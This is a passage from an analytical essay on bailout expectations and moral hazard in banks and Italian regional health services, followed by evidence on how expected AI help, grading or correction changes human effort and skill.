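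An AI backstop with an announced end date could cause a similar rush. Suppose a ministry's AI agents repair neglected hospital software for free, and the ministry announces that this will end in four years. Hospitals then have four years to put off their own maintenance and hand over as many faults as they can. They would gain less by putting off maintenance if the ministry capped each hospital's free repairs based on its claims before the announcement, but nobody has tested this.

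### Making creditors pay

Governments rescued many banks in the financial crisis, including the Landesbanken. The largest private banks had no written guarantee, but many of their creditors had behaved as if one existed. In *Prone to Fail* (2018), the economist Darrell Duffie describes creditors competing to lend to the biggest American financial firms at very low interest rates, which encouraged those firms to grow on borrowed money.

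After 2008, governments tried to make it possible to refuse a bailout. A large bank must now have a resolution plan, which explains how the authorities could keep its essential services running while they wind up or reorganise the rest. It must also issue loss-absorbing debt, meaning bonds whose holders know they may bear losses. The authorities can then use a bail-in, which makes shareholders and creditors cover the losses instead of taxpayers.

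Suppose a bank has assets of 100. It owes 82 to depositors and 12 to holders of loss-absorbing bonds, which leaves 6 for shareholders. It then loses 8 on bad loans. Its assets are now worth 92, so the shareholders have nothing left and the bank is 2 short of what it owes. In a bailout, the government puts in new capital and the bondholders get their 12 back. In a bail-in, the authorities cancel the old shares and convert the bonds into new shares. The bondholders then own a bank worth 10 after deposits, so they lose 2, while depositors lose nothing and can still use their accounts.

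American regulators planned to do this at only one company in each banking group, the parent, so that its branches and subsidiaries could stay open. The method is called single point of entry. In *Too Big and Unable to Fail*, the law professors Lubben and Wilmarth express serious doubts that it will work as advertised.

Bail-in works as a commitment device because it makes a bailout easier to refuse, since creditors can lose money while the bank's services continue. But it does not forbid a bailout. The Niskanen Center's *Bailouts forever* argues that most politicians will still prefer one, because they hate to impose losses on anybody and fear the damage that a failing bank could do. *Twelve years after the financial crisis* also concluded that resolving the largest banks was still unworkable, because bail-in lacked political acceptance and the European Union lacked enough money to support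 a bank while the authorities reorganised it.

### What investors came to expect

As with the Swiss cantons, borrowing costs can suggest whether lenders expect a rescue. When a bank becomes insolvent, its shareholders normally lose everything whether or not the bank is rescued, but its creditors lose money only if it isn't. Researchers can therefore use share and option prices to estimate how likely insolvency is, and the interest on the bank's debt to estimate how likely a rescue is.

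In a simplified calculation, the extra interest creditors need is the chance of insolvency, times the chance that no rescue comes, times the share of their money they would then lose. If these are 2%, 5% and 50%, creditors need about 0.05 percentage points. If the chance of no rescue rises to 13.5%, they need 0.135 points, or 170% more, although the bank is no more likely to become insolvent.

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found an increase of about this size. Using a more elaborate model of the largest American banks, they estimated that wholesale borrowing, adjusted for insolvency risk, cost these banks roughly 170% more after the crisis. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), prices before the crisis implied only about a 5% chance that the government would let creditors take losses, which rose to around 10%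 afterwards and eventually to as much as 20%.

So the rules, or something else that happened at the same time, persuaded investors that a rescue was less certain, but they still thought one was likely. The average chance of a rescue in the same model is still about 87%. These percentages depend on the model and include whatever extra payment investors want for bearing losses in a crisis, so they are not straightforward forecasts.

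Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, tries to trace how this affected risk-taking. Falasconi observes that after 2010 American banks paid more to borrow even though option prices implied that they were less likely to default. Weaker finances alone should have raised both borrowing costs and the implied chance of default. Of an increase of 0.34 percentage points in borrowing costs, Falasconi attributes 0.28 to a lower expected chance of rescue and 0.18 to weaker finances, and finds that stricter capital rules reduced the increase by 0.12.

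In Falasconi's model, a bank that pays more for its debt borrows less and demands a higher return on risky assets. Banks withdrew from some risky business after 2010, such as loans to heavily indebted companies. Falasconi estimates that lower bailout expectations explain about half of the increase in the extra return banks demanded for risk, and that stricter regulation explains most of the rest. The two changes happened at almost the same time, so this split depends heavily on the model. The estimate is still consistent with the behaviour of the savings banks, which also became more cautious when they expected less support.

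### March 2023

Two bank failures in March 2023 tested how far governments would go to rescue banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology firms, had put large amounts of new deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March, the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss and needed capital (Danielsson, 2026, *Bailouts*). Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the authorities closed the bank on 10 March.

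American deposit insurance covered 250,000 dollars per depositor, but most of the bank's deposits were above that limit. The ten largest accounts alone held 13.3 billion dollars. The authorities protected all the bank's deposits in the United States anyway, using an exception for threats to the whole financial system. Other banks paid for this through a special charge. Shareholders and the parent company's bondholders lost everything.

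That would hardly reassure the managers and shareholders of another bank. In the earlier effort formula, the rescue was close to certain, but the people in charge kept almost nothing. The rescue benefited the depositors, many of them companies with finance departments that could have read the bank's accounts, and they have learned that they may not need to. Because the bank was too small to face the strictest American rules, customers of other medium-sized banks could draw the same conclusion.

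Credit Suisse was a closer test of the new system because it was on the official list of about thirty banks whose failure could threaten the world economy, and it had bonds designed to absorb losses. Di Stefano, Lengwiler and Rishabh describe its failure as a test of whether governments could and would keep the promise they had made after 2008. Clients withdrew 184 billion francs between the start of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023. Investors also saw the danger, and in June 2022 they demanded 9.75% interest on one type of its bonds.

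On 19 March the Swiss government passed an emergency decree instead of using the resolution procedure, and arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. Danielsson puts the central bank's support at up to 200 billion francs in loans, half of them federally guaranteed. The government also promised UBS 9 billion francs of protection against losses. UBS gave up the guarantees later that year, and they cost the state nothing. Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, nevertheless called the deal "a bitter pill we had to swallow" (quoted in Böni and Zimmermann).

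Holders of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds did lose their money when the Swiss regulator wrote off all of the bonds, which are designed to absorb losses while a bank is still operating. But shareholders, who normally lose their money first, shared the 3 billion francs that UBS paid. Regulators in the EU and Britain quickly announced that they would continue to impose losses on shareholders before AT1 bondholders.

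A rescue can shape expectations even if the rescuer gets all its money back. Creditors who did not hold AT1 bonds saw that the state would arrange a sale rather than impose a bail-in on them. The state may also find it harder to refuse a rescue next time, because UBS is now much bigger and Switzerland has no comparable bank left to buy it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is Too Big to Fail Over?* (2023) says that too big to fail "never went anywhere" and dismisses the idea that creditors of UBS or JP Morgan could face losses. Berndt and colleagues' estimates stop at about the time of these failures, so they provide little evidence of what investors learned from them.

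In October 2025 a Swiss court revoked the order that had written off the AT1 bonds. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Danielsson. If the bondholders win, regulators elsewhere may hesitate to write off similar bonds over a weekend. Danielsson writes that, as of 2026, governments have procedures for closing a bank without a bailout but make exceptions when they think the whole system is at risk. The procedures can handle one failure, but in a general crisis, imposing losses on one bank's creditors can frighten the creditors of other banks.

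The authorities often cannot tell in time whether a bank is insolvent or merely short of cash, and Danielsson notes that they tend to err on the side of caution. If AI could value a bank's loans over a weekend, the authorities could bail in its creditors with more confidence. Faster valuation would not make ministers more willing to impose losses, and it would help least in a general crisis, when the value of every bank's loans depends on what happens to the other banks.

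### Collective moral hazard

If governments refuse to save one bank but cannot refuse to save many, each bank has a reason to fail when the others do. Economists call this collective moral hazard. The best-known account is a 2012 paper by Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole, who considered rescues that help all banks at once, such as a cut in interest rates. Such a cut also harms the rest of the economy, so a central bank will not make one to save a single bank. Suppose the cut would do 25 units of harm and each bank failure would do 10. The central bank will let two banks fail, but it will cut rates if three are in trouble.

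The Hungarian managers who waited for a general bailout made a similar calculation, but only about whether to reform. A bank also chooses which risks to take, and it can gain by taking the same ones as its competitors. Suppose two banks can each lend on property in the north or the south. Each region has a 10% chance of a crash, independent of the other. If one bank fails, the government sells it cheaply to the survivor and its owners lose everything. If both fail, nobody is left to buy them, so the government has to rescue both.

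If the banks choose different regions, each fails 10% of the time. When one fails, the other survives nine times out of ten, so each bank's owners have a 9% chance of losing everything. If both choose the north, each still fails 10% of the time, but they always fail together, and the owners never lose. Neither bank is riskier by itself, but the chance that both fail at once rises from 1% to 10%, and taxpayers bear the losses.

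When banks failed in 2023, Switzerland could sell Credit Suisse to UBS because UBS was healthy, and Britain could sell Silicon Valley Bank's UK subsidiary to HSBC. If those buyers had held the same bad assets, both governments would have had far fewer choices.

Sinclair (2025), in *Executive Authority and Household Bailouts*, argues that market prices allow millions of people to take the same risk in order to force a rescue, as two banks can do by watching each other. Each household can infer from a risky asset's high price that many others hold it too, and therefore that a crash would hurt enough people for the government to step in. In Sinclair's model, the law stops the government from helping in normal times, but the government can override it when distress is widespread enough. One of his examples is China's property crisis, in which more than half of the fifty largest developers collapsed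 and the authorities mainly helped homeowners rather than developers.

Sinclair's model also predicts that such expectations can appear suddenly. While legal limits on the government are strong, weakening them slightly has no effect, because no plausible number of distressed households could force a rescue. Once the limits weaken past a certain point, taking the same risk becomes worthwhile for households, and many take it at once. A no-bailout rule could therefore seem to be holding for years while it was weakening.

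Whether AI would strengthen collective moral hazard depends on what makes rescue scarce. In the example with the interest-rate cut, banks gain from failing together because a broad rescue is expensive. Suppose instead that a rescuer has AI tools that can repair any number of failing hospitals for a total cost of 5. If a single failure did damage of 10, the rescuer would use the tools even for one hospital, so hospitals would have no reason to copy one another's risks. They would still have the ordinary reason to take less care, because a hospital that failed alone would be rescued.

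The incentive would reverse if the rescuer had only enough computing power or staff to repair three hospitals at a time. A hospital that failed alone would get help at once, but it might wait for months if twenty others failed with it. Managers would then have a reason to avoid depending on the same systems as other hospitals, provided they believed the government could not find more capacity in an emergency.

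## Italian regional health services under recovery plans

Since 2007, Italy has tried to harden its regions' budgets without being able to threaten closure, because no government will let all of a region's hospitals shut. Italy also can't sell a region's hospitals over a weekend, the way Switzerland could sell Credit Suisse to another bank.

### Deficits that the state paid off late

In Italy's national health service, founded in 1978, the central government decides which services everyone is entitled to and provides much of the money, while the regions run the hospitals. *Bailing Out Expectations and Public Health Expenditure* (Bordignon and Turati, 2009) describes how the funding worked in the 1990s. Each December the government fixed the total for the next year, then divided it among the regions by a formula, with some bargaining. Two or three years later it usually found that it had underestimated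 the regions' needs, and paid off part of their deficits.

Regions knew money would come, but not when or how much. Five governments took eight years to cover 80% of the deficits that regions ran from 1986 to 1994. By 2002 the state had left 40% of Puglia's deficits unpaid but only 2% of Molise's, and three regions had received more than they had overspent.

The regions complained that the government deliberately underfunded services it had ordered them to provide, while the government blamed the regions for wasting money. Both may have been right. A government that sets a health budget too low improves this year's accounts and pays the difference later, so some of these bailouts were late payments for services the state had required.

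### When regions believed the refusal

At the start of the 1990s, Italy's regions were spending 25% more on health than their budgets allowed. The country then went through a currency crisis in 1992 and a long effort to meet the Maastricht Treaty's conditions for joining the euro. By 1995 the regional health deficits had almost disappeared, even though central funding had fallen in real terms.

Bordignon and Turati explain this with a model in which a region does not know whether the government is tough enough to refuse a bailout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region gains 10 if it overspends and the state pays, 6 if it keeps to a tight budget, and nothing if it overspends and the state refuses. It will keep to the budget if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 40%. A weak government can exploit this doubt by setting a tight budget, just as a tough one would. Regions had more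 reason to believe this bluff in the 1990s, because overspending could keep Italy out of the euro.

The study used data on 15 regions from 1990 to 1999 to test whether expecting a bailout affected regional health spending. It stood in for expectations with circumstances that should have shaped them, such as how far Italy's deficit exceeded the European average and how much tax a region could raise itself. Regional spending followed central funding more closely when these circumstances made a bailout less likely. Regions run by the same parties as the national government also held their spending down more. After Italy qualified for the euro, health spending began to accelerate again.

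The timing fits the theory, but several of these measures changed for every region at once, so other national events could explain part of the result. Hospital pay, for example, was set by national bargaining, and restraint there would have cut regional spending whatever the regions expected. In one of Bordignon and Turati's own checks, the effect of funding on spending was also slightly weaker from 1993 to 1997, when the theory predicts it should have been strongest.

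### What a region had to give up

The government had said that regions would have to cover their own deficits from 2001, but it kept covering them. By 2006 the regions were overspending by 6 billion euros a year. *The challenge and the future of health care turnaround plans* (Ferrè, Cuccurullo and Lega, 2012) puts the regions' cumulative deficit at 38 billion euros.

From 2007 the national government attached conditions to its bailouts. Lazio, the region around Rome, had run up 10 billion euros of health debts. The government gave it 2.3 billion and guaranteed another 5.8 billion, but only after the region had raised its taxes and produced a detailed plan to control spending. The government also set aside 3 billion euros to help regions that signed a recovery plan cover their 2001–2005 deficits.

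According to *I Piani di Rientro della sanità regionale* (Bordignon, Coretti and Turati, 2019), a region had to adopt a recovery plan if its health deficit reached 7% of its funding, or if it could not cover a smaller deficit. The government later lowered the threshold to 5%. Under the rules in force from 2010, the consequences became more severe at each stage.

| Stage | What happens to the region |
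|---|---|
| The deficit is too large | A business tax rises by 0.15 percentage points and an income tax surcharge by 0.30. The region cannot replace departing health staff until the end of the second following year, or spend on anything non-compulsory |
| These measures do not close the gap | The region submits a three-year plan for the national cabinet to approve. Ministries check it every quarter, and extra funding depends on it |
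| The region does not carry out the plan | Its president becomes a commissioner with orders to do so. The heads of its health bodies lose their posts, and both taxes rise again |
| The commissioner fails too | The government appoints its own commissioner, at the region's expense |

Ten regions have had recovery plans, and five came under commissioners. The weakest part of the design was that a region's president could become its commissioner, and so, as Bordignon and colleagues put it, a commissioner of himself. A 2011 law would have removed presidents whose regions collapsed financially and barred them from office for ten years, but the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2013.

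### Whether spending fell

The regions' combined health deficit fell from 6 billion euros in 2006 to about 1 billion in 2014. *Hardening subnational budget constraints via administrative subordination* (Bordignon, Coretti and colleagues, 2020) used data from 2000 to 2014 to compare regions with and without plans, before and after the plans began. It found that the plans slowed spending and almost eliminated deficits, and that both effects were stronger under a commissioner.

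Most of the improvement came from lower spending. Calabria is so poor that its tax increases covered only about a tenth of its deficit. The hiring freeze reduced the number of doctors, nurses and other staff, and commissioners saved considerable sums by renegotiating contracts with private clinics.

The state had taken many decisions away from regional managers, so smaller deficits do not prove that the managers had become more careful. A better test is how regions behaved when they feared a plan but did not yet have one. Beraldo, Collaro and Marino (2020), in *Do Harder Local Budget Constraints Affect Patient Mobility?*, found that regions whose plans started in 2009 or 2010 had been cutting beds and hospitals since 2007. They conclude that these regions were trying to keep their independence. But the health ministry was also pressing regions without plans to cut beds, so fear of a plan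 may explain only part of the cuts.

### Avoidable deaths

Arcà, Principe and Van Doorslaer (2020), in *Death by austerity?*, examined whether the cuts increased avoidable deaths, which are deaths, mostly among people under 75, from causes that timely and effective care can often prevent. They used data on 20 regions from 2004 to 2014 and, as in the Swedish studies, instrumental variables to isolate the changes in health spending that the plans had caused.

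The plans cut spending by about 68 euros per person a year, or 3.8%, and avoidable deaths rose by about 3% among both men and women. Cancer accounted for much of the increase. Regions with plans also lost 6.5% of their hospital beds and 4% of their health staff, and hospital admissions fell by 8.5%. The estimated harm from each euro cut was greater in regions with commissioners.

Avoidable death rates were falling across Italy in these years, so the 3% is relative to what they would have been without the plans. At 2014 rates, it comes to about two extra deaths a year for every 100,000 men and one and a half for every 100,000 women. With a saving of 68 euros per person, that is roughly one extra death for every 4 million euros saved. This estimate leaves out non-fatal illness and any benefits from spending the money elsewhere.

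The method assumes that the plans affected deaths only through spending. That is doubtful, because the plans also involved replacing managers and reorganising hospitals. If those changes also did harm, Arcà and colleagues have overstated the harm from each euro cut, although the plans as a whole could still have caused the extra deaths. The recession that began in 2008 could also have contributed. However, the researchers adjusted for regional incomes and found no significant rise in deaths that health care could not have prevented, which makes general hardship a less likely explanation.

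### How far the studies conflict

In their 2020 study, Bordignon and colleagues found no significant effect on health, which they tested using overall and infant mortality. Arcà and colleagues found no significant change in overall mortality either, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. If avoidable deaths were a tenth of all deaths, a 3% rise in them would raise the total by only 0.3%, which would be very hard to detect in 20 regions. The plans could therefore have caused avoidable deaths without a detectable rise in total deaths in either study.

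Studies disagree about hospital use. Arcà and colleagues found a large fall in admissions, while Bordignon and colleagues found no significant effect. A fall could be an improvement if the avoided admissions were unnecessary, and the 2019 paper by Bordignon and colleagues reports that the share of inappropriate admissions fell in regions with commissioners.

That paper also reports that the health ministry's scores for essential care improved in every region with a plan. But it cites researchers who compared local health authorities on either side of regional borders and found that those under plans had become more efficient mainly at the services the ministry scored.

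Regions have less control over patients' choices, because Italians can go to hospital in any region and their home region pays for the treatment. Beraldo and colleagues studied the years 2003 to 2017 and estimated that the plans raised the share of hospital patients treated outside their home region by 15–18%, or by 18–25% where there was a commissioner. The share started at about 10%, so the increase was around two percentage points. It disappeared once they adjusted for the number of hospitals and beds and how heavily the beds were used, which suggests that patients left because of the cuts. In 2020, Bordignon and colleagues had found a smaller increase and warned against treating the plans as its cause. The two teams also counted differently, since Beraldo and colleagues treated a region as affected from 2007 even if its plan began later.

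When patients travelled to other regions for treatment, their home region still had to pay for it, which offset some of the savings from its recovery plan. Patients who could not afford to travel had to use the services that remained in their region.

These studies of deaths may also have missed later harm, because their data end in 2014, only four years after the last plans began. In *One plus one makes less than two?*, Balia, Brau and Pau (2025) found that a related reform, the merger of local health authorities, was followed by a significant rise in death rates that started only after four years. On balance, the evidence that the plans reduced deficits is strong. The evidence that they caused deaths is weaker but worrying, and the lack of a visible rise in total deaths does little to rebut it.

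### Rescue with loss of control

The Italian state kept paying for health care but changed what a region had to give up in return. In terms of the earlier effort formula, the chance of rescue stayed high while the share that managers kept after a rescue fell.

Such conditions are easier to enforce than a threat of closure. *Restricted Bailouts and the Commitment Problem in Federations* (2023) models bailouts that come with prescribed tax rates and savings. These conditions make a bailout less attractive to the region, but the central government wants them. A government that would back down from closing a hospital therefore has little reason to drop the conditions once a region has failed. From 2007 to 2019, every Italian government, whatever its party, kept the plans, and some of the same finance ministry officials ran them throughout.

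The same preference can make a government slow to give control back. Ciaccio's *The Impact of a Cost-containment Measure on the Quality of Regional Health* counts three regions that have left their plans and seven that remain. Campania, which signed in 2007, asked to leave, but the state refused. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tar ruling*, an administrative court found the reasons for the refusal inadequate because the region had met the minimum standards of care since 2023. Managers have less reason to balance the budget if doing so does not restore their autonomy.

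Public hospitals in California had a similar problem. The economist Mark Duggan studied them in 2000, after the state began paying more to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Private hospitals kept the extra income, but public hospitals gained little because the local governments that owned them cut their own contributions. An owner that covers a hospital's losses may also take its gains, and the hospital's managers then have little reason to earn more. Duggan found no sign that the extra spending improved poor patients' health.

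AI could make it easier to take control of a failing service, but no one has tested its effects. A commissioner has to run hospitals whose managers have just left, and AI agents might do some of that work. But the same agents could carry out a bad plan faster, and a ministry that judged them by its own scores might not notice the harm.

### When a hard constraint is worse than a soft one

Besfamille and Lockwood (2008) conclude in *Bailouts in federations* that a hard budget constraint is not always best. In their model, a region can avoid needing a bailout by making a burdensome effort. It may make too little effort and invest too much under a soft constraint, because other regions help pay for the bailout. But a hard constraint may lead it to make too much effort and turn down investments that would benefit the country.

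Suppose a region can pay to build a hospital wing worth 10 to its residents. There is a 30% chance that finishing it will cost 5 more than planned, so the expected overrun is 1.5. The region has no reserves, so if the overrun happened it would have to abandon the wing unless it got help. It could remove the risk by spending 2.5 on extra planning. The table shows the gain to the whole country under three rules, at different building costs. All the numbers are invented.

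| Building cost | No rescue | Free rescue | Rescue that the region repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0 (not built) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 (not built) | −0.5 | 0 (not built) |

Without a rescue, the region spends 2.5 on planning to avoid an average loss of 1.5, and it never builds the wing that costs 8. With a free rescue, it also builds the wing that costs 9, because somebody else pays for the overrun. Only a rescue that the region repays gives the best result in every row. Italy's automatic tax increases were a step toward repayment, but Calabria's experience shows that a poor region can repay little.

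If AI cut the cost of an overrun from 5 to 1, the wings costing 8 and 9 would both be worth starting and finishing, with gains of 1.7 and 0.7. A region that still expected no help and had no reserves would build neither. Free rescue would then do harm only for wings costing between 9.7 and 10, instead of between 8.5 and 10. In the refinancing model, however, cheaper rescue could lead to many bad projects, because the entrepreneur risked none of her own money. So cheaper rescue should be safer when an institution pays the initial cost itself than when it spends other people's money from the start. This conclusion comes from the invented example, and no one has measured the effect for AI.

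## Experiments on human effort when AI help is expected

The evidence about AI itself concerns individual workers, students, doctors and sports officials rather than regions and banks. Some used AI while doing a task, and others knew that AI would check or grade their work. A few worked alone, knowing that AI might put things right if they failed. Only this last group had reason to expect a rescue, and researchers have studied it least.

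For his 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review job applications and gave some of them a more accurate AI than others. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately. But the AI gave its advice before the recruiters decided, so the experiment did not test the effect of being rescued by AI.

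### When a machine can overrule the official

Professional tennis comes closest to a test of expected rescue. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have it settled by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Officials still made the first call without seeing the Hawk-Eye result, but they knew it might correct them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares first calls in 109 matches played without the challenge system and 589 played with it. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in all the matches, so the researchers could find errors that nobody had challenged.

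Officials' first calls showed no sign of becoming less accurate when players could challenge them using Hawk-Eye, as would be expected if officials had relied on it as a safety net. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance. But the kind of error changed. Before challenges were introduced, officials wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm out. Afterwards, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, while the rate at which they wrongly called "out" balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line was 4.1 points lower.

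A wrong "in" call is easy to correct because the reversal usually settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after reversing it the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Officials seem to have shifted towards the mistakes that Hawk-Eye could easily correct. An institution with an AI backstop might do the same, neglecting work that AI can easily redo while taking care over the rest. Its overall failure rate would then be a poor measure of how the backstop had changed its behaviour.

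The comparison is not a true experiment because nobody assigned the system at random, and only seven of the tournaments took place before challenges were introduced. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments they observed both with and without challenges, the shift in errors was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance.

Accuracy may have held up for two reasons that fit the earlier effort formula. Challenges corrected only 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls, so officials could not count on rescue. Corrections were also shown on a large screen in front of the crowd, which presumably did some harm to the official's reputation. A correction that was certain and private might have had a different effect.

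Baseball now has a similar system. According to *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the machine confirms the umpire's call. Early studies cited by Almog and colleagues suggest that baseball umpires also adjust their close calls in response.

In a cleaner test, researchers would tell participants before they start that AI will redo any work they get wrong. They would vary how likely the AI is to redo it and how much of their pay participants keep, and measure how carefully participants work. No known experiment does all of this.

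### When a machine does the grading

AI can also judge work without repairing it, so workers can't rely on it to fix their mistakes. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, with a one-dollar bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. They told about half the workers that a person would grade the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would.

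Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) in less time (85 seconds, compared with 94). Their captions received grades 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower than others of the same length, whether people or an AI model did the grading. These workers were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, judging mainly by how often they pasted text.

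The finding about quality is less certain than the findings about length and speed. Expecting ChatGPT made people write more, so comparing captions of the same length may mean comparing naturally wordy writers with people who were padding. Random assignment no longer fully guards against such differences in that comparison.

Grading all the captions with AI cost $11.67, plus a day's work on the program, while paying three graduate students to grade them cost $6,480. A ministry that replaced its inspectors with AI audits might save on a similar scale. If hospitals responded as the caption writers did, the ministry would receive longer but less carefully written reports.

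### Giving up when the help has gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions. A randomly chosen group had a sidebar with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, that could supply the answers. The researchers removed the sidebar without warning before the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The table compares results on those three problems.

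| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in problems skipped was small enough to be due to chance.

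How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they later worked without it. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems on their own. People who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group.

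These experiments do not show that expecting a rescue reduces effort. Neither group had AI to fall back on for the last three problems, so the difference between them must come from the effects of earlier AI use, such as less practice or a changed sense of how long a problem should take. Withdrawing an AI backstop may restore an institution's reason to take care, but only after its staff have lost some of their ability to do the work.

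Studies of AI's effect on learning have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several randomized experiments. In one by Barcaui, with 120 participants, those who could use a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. But Contractor and Reyes, who supervised 211 people during the test, found that access to AI raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the AI for explanations. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

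*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the cost of asking AI for help with logic puzzles and found that people asked significantly more often when it cost less. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) reports that programming students felt less motivated partly because they knew they could use AI, whether or not they used it. This is close to expecting a rescue, but students' accounts of their motivation do not measure how much less they worked.

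### Doctors after routine AI use

During a colonoscopy, AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors at four Polish centres did without AI once it had become routine in their other procedures. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn cancerous, in 28.4% of their unassisted procedures in the three months before AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, and the mix of patients may have changed.

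A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rate after AI use was no better or worse than the rate before it. The rate hardly changed among experienced doctors, and the margin of error makes a decline as large as the Polish estimate unlikely.

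The Norwegian evidence on beginners is weaker because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that early training with AI improved doctors' later work, though they studied only six doctors. A lasting loss of skill is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. None of these studies tests expected rescue, because the doctors knew that no AI would catch what they missed in an unassisted procedure.

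### Paying people to think for themselves

People may follow AI simply because working something out takes effort. If so, an employer could pay them to make that effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem herself. A correct answer earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and solving the problem costs her λ in effort. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and she would be right with probability P_H, she accepts its answer whenever

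P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a correct answer earns 10, a wrong one costs 10 and the effort costs λ = 2. The last term is then 0.1, so a person who would be right 80% of the time (P_H = 0.8) accepts the answer of an AI that is right only 70% of the time. This is rational, because the extra accuracy is worth only as much to her as the effort costs. A bonus of λ/P_H, here 2.5, for each correct answer she finds herself removes the bias.

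Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses for working without AI on 180 people who could use an AI's advice to identify distorted images. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence for solving the image without the AI. A third also earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence for solving it without the AI, but only when the AI had low confidence in its answer. No one in any group could earn more than £1.80. The targeted bonus reduced excessive reliance on the AI and improved accuracy. The flat bonus led people to pursue the extra pay at the expense of accuracy.

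The experimenters lowered the ordinary reward to make room for the targeted bonus, so the most that anyone could be paid did not rise, as it does with the bonus for finishing early in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. But to target the bonus, they had to know where the AI was weak. A ministry that wanted to reward hospitals for fixing their own faults would need similar knowledge, or it might pay them for work that AI could do better.

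### Good advice and shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to a whole community, while context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, helps only with the case at hand. A person who studies a case learns some of both but is rewarded only for getting that case right. If AI gives her accurate advice about the case, she has less reason to study it, and the community gains less general knowledge from her.

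General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is its precision, e is each person's effort and I is the number of people who share what they learn, then its precision in the next period is

X′ = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λIe)].

Here λ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. People put in more effort when general knowledge is good, because it helps them understand their own case, and less when the AI is more accurate.

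Whether knowledge declines or disappears depends on how strongly people's effort responds to a change in its reward. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% cut in the reward lowers effort by about 4%. When the stock of knowledge, X, is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If people are making just enough effort to maintain X and X then halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort only halves, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

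If the elasticity is below 4, better AI advice lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. If the elasticity is above 4, a community can keep its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and more accurate AI raises the amount it needs. Beyond a certain accuracy, every such community ends up with no general knowledge. In both cases, making AI more accurate may raise long-run welfare at first but eventually lowers it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might deliberately make the advice less precise. They also find that better sharing of what people learn always helps.

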